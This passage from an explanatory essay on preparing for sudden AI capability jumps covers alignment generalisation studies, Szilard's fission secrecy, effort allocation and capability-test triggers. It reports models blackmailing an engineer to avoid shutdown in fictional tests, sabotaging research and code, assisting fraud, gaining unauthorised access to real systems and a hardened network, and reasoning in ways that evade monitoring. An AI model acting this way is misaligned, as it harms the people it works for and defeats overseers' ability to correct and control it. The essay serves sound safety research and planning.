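Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that evolution is a poor comparison. Natural selection could adjust only people's genes, while most of what they knew came from learning during their lives. Much of that knowledge died with them until language and culture let it accumulate, and then human abilities grew quickly. AI developers already train models on accumulated human knowledge, and they directly adjust what a model has learned. Pope's reply weakens the analogy, but Soares's point about beliefs and goals doesn't depend on the analogy.

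In 2022, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind split the argument into three claims: an AI system's abilities will spread across many fields, perhaps suddenly; existing alignment methods will fail when this happens; and people won't be able to intervene. Someone who expects gradual progress can accept that methods will fail but still hope to see the first failures in weaker systems, with time to respond.

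Even with gradual progress, researchers can't safely test the most important case, where an AI system could successfully go rogue. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls such situations "dangerous inputs". Researchers therefore have to make the system behave well on safe inputs and find reasons to expect the same on dangerous ones. A jump makes this harder because the last system they studied would have been much weaker than the new one.

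Christiano sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before broadly superhuman AI, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He thinks this could happen without a new technology, because a model that tries to hack a website for reward could become one that would try to take over a government just by getting smarter. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) is also very worried about future language models, though he considers most current ones fairly well aligned.

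Another hope is that future AI systems will solve the problem while they are improving rapidly. Patel (2026), introducing an interview with Christiano, reports that Christiano thinks better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano warns against relying on AI systems for a solution. He expects any delay people achieve to be chaotic and to last months or years rather than decades. AI systems might still be producing superficially convincing "slop" when asked for new ideas, and people would have little time to check it.

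### Whether alignment training carries over

Researchers can at least measure whether good behaviour learned in one situation carries over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with fictional tests that tempt an AI agent to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

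The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which only reduced the rate to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

The most efficient training used examples where a human user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, which was much less like the test. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, whereas direct practice had improved the test result without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave,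 and without this step the rate was 19%.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning also targeted harmless behaviour. Rewarding a model heavily for finishing difficult tasks would have been a harder test.

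These results are encouraging for new situations but provide little evidence about much more capable systems. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They saw improvements after applying the methods to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but warned that the methods might become less effective as models become more capable.

There is some evidence that alignment methods developed on one model also work on larger ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Training a model 4.7 times as large on the same data takes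 about 4.7 times as much computation. At 2024's fourfold annual growth rate, computation increases that much in a little over a year, so the experiment doesn't cover a large jump. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Models have also misbehaved outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blamed its operational security, and also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's alignment blog also describes cases in which leading models from several developers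 sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, since Kutasov and colleagues tried methods that didn't carry over well before they found some that did. Until there is better evidence, planners should probably assume that a method works only on models and in situations similar to those tested.

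### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Szilard started preparing for nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build them. In 1936 he assigned his patent on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, after the War Office had seen no reason for secrecy. The secrecy protected very little, because the patent was so speculative.

When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he soon began asking other physicists not to publish. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris. Nobody had yet shown that fission released the extra neutrons needed for a chain reaction. In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected them in New York, as did Fermi's group. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication.

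Szilard's voluntary agreement failed because Joliot-Curie's team, one of the leading groups, wouldn't join. In April the team published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and the New York groups published their papers too. Physicists in Germany read the French result and alerted their government, which held a meeting on uranium before the end of the month.

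Szilard had more success after the war began. In 1940 he got Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. The physicist Gregory Breit also organised a committee to review papers on fission before American journals published them. In Germany, Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Publishing Fermi's result could have exposed the mistake, although historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered. However, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

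Szilard had been thinking about the danger for five years, so he could act within weeks of hearing about fission. His most useful preparation was considering who should learn of a dangerous discovery, and he could do that without knowing which element could sustain a chain reaction.

AI companies could prepare in the same way by agreeing now on whom to tell about a sudden advance and how to protect it. Patel reports that Christiano wants them to stop improving their algorithms until they can prevent theft of their models and research secrets. As in 1939, a voluntary agreement could fail if one leading group refused to join.

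### How much effort a jump deserves

Suppose a research team divides its effort between the path it expects and a jump that would make its usual methods useless. Let p be the probability of the jump, x the share of effort spent preparing for it, and w how many times as valuable that preparation is if the jump happens as ordinary preparation is if it doesn't. Assume that benefits grow with the square root of effort, so four times the effort brings twice the benefit. The expected benefit is

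(1 − p)√(1 − x) + pw√x,

which is greatest when x/(1 − x) = (pw/(1 − p))².

If p is 10% and w is 3, the right side is (0.3/0.9)², or 1/9, so preparing for the jump should get 10% of the effort. If p is 20%, the right side is (0.6/0.8)², or about 0.56, and the share rises to 36%. The table also gives the share for logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort adds the same benefit.

| Probability of the jump | Best share with square-root returns | Best share with logarithmic returns |
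|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 36% | 43% |
| 30% | 62% | 56% |

The probability, the factor of three and the shape of the returns are all guesses. AI Impacts' historical average gives about a 1% chance of a large robust jump in a single trend over ten years, while Sempere guessed about 30% for AI. Under square-root returns, the best share of the team's effort to spend preparing for a jump is almost nothing at 1% and more than half at 30%.

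Smaller errors in the estimated probability lose less of the benefit. If the true probability is 20% but the team plans for 10%, it still gets 95% of the greatest possible benefit. If it does no work on the jump, it gets 80%. However, the formula assumes square-root returns, which make the first hours on any neglected problem extremely valuable, so the result always includes some work on each problem. The formula would be misleading for a project that needs ten people before it achieves anything. It also leaves out work that would help whether or not the jump happens, such as better computer security.

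Christiano's estimate of 20 to 30% may be a better starting point than the rate at which technologies jump, because existing methods could fail even without a jump. At 25%, with preparation equally valuable either way (w = 1), the formula gives a ratio of (0.25/0.75)² = 1/9, or 10% of the total effort. This fits his view that most alignment work should build scientific understanding, with "a bit of effort" going to fundamentally new methods.

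Paul Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is trying to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to predict when it will change in new situations. Christiano gives the researchers about a 10% chance of achieving their most ambitious goals before AI makes their work obsolete. The project is a way to prepare for the failure of existing methods without having to guess what technology comes next.

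### Scenarios that break one assumption

Scenario writers can divide their effort too, by writing a detailed anchored scenario and a few shorter variants that each break one stated assumption. CFG's *The future of AI* does something similar with five scenarios, based on whether AI research speeds up sharply and whether one developer or several lead the field. Each lists its assumptions and has two endings.

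In the "Plateau" scenario, progress slows and a leading company stakes everything on a training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending, the result is disappointing and investors pull out, but people keep using the AI they already have. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and within months criminals are using versions without safeguards. Better cybersecurity helps in both endings, so a government could invest in it without knowing which to expect.

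Writers also have to drop assumptions that turn out to be wrong. "Plateau", for example, assumes that progress levels off by late 2026, but METR's measured trend was getting steeper.

Variants for alignment planning could look like this:

| Assumption in the main scenario | Variant | Early sign | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models need enormous numbers of chips | A new learning method needs very few | Small experimental systems match much larger models | An agreement on whom to tell and how to protect the result |
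| People can monitor models by reading their reasoning | Models solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down | Scores rise when models may not reason in writing | Tools that inspect activity inside the model |
| Alignment training carries over to stronger models | It stops working above some level of ability | Models do well on familiar safety tests but worse on new ones | New alignment methods and agreed conditions for a pause |

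The second variant is already partly real. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A scenario writer could predict this without assuming that any company had adopted neuralese.

### When capability tests should trigger safety measures

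Companies can prepare for the abilities a jump would bring without predicting when it will happen. A company can promise not to use or release a model that reaches a certain level on a test unless particular protections are in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks like this in 2023 and 2024.

The trigger has to be well below the dangerous level, because abilities keep growing between tests and while the company prepares protections. Suppose models become dangerous when they can do tasks that take a person 100 hours, and the company tests every three months and needs six months to prepare. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they can grow by a factor of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7, in those nine months, so the trigger should be at about 18 hours. If a model might also be three months ahead of the trend, as Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to be, the factor rises to about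 ten and the trigger falls to 10 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which can do tasks that take a working week, would already have passed both triggers.

A single training run could produce the whole jump, so testing on a fixed timetable isn't enough. The early frameworks therefore also tied tests to effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI planned to test at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

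Suppose a 90-day training run uses compute at a steady rate and ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested. Testing at every fourfold increase means one test after about 23 days and another at the end. Testing at every doubling adds tests on about days 11 and 45, but still leaves half the run between the last two tests. A company worried about a jump late in training would need extra tests in the second half.

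The choice of test matters as much as the timing. A company watching only for complete successes would have had no warning before GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network. It could get earlier warning by scoring partial progress, using challenges of graded difficulty, or giving existing models extra training on the task to see what they can almost do.

It also needs enough attempts. A model that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. To rule out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence, the company would need about 60 failures in a row.
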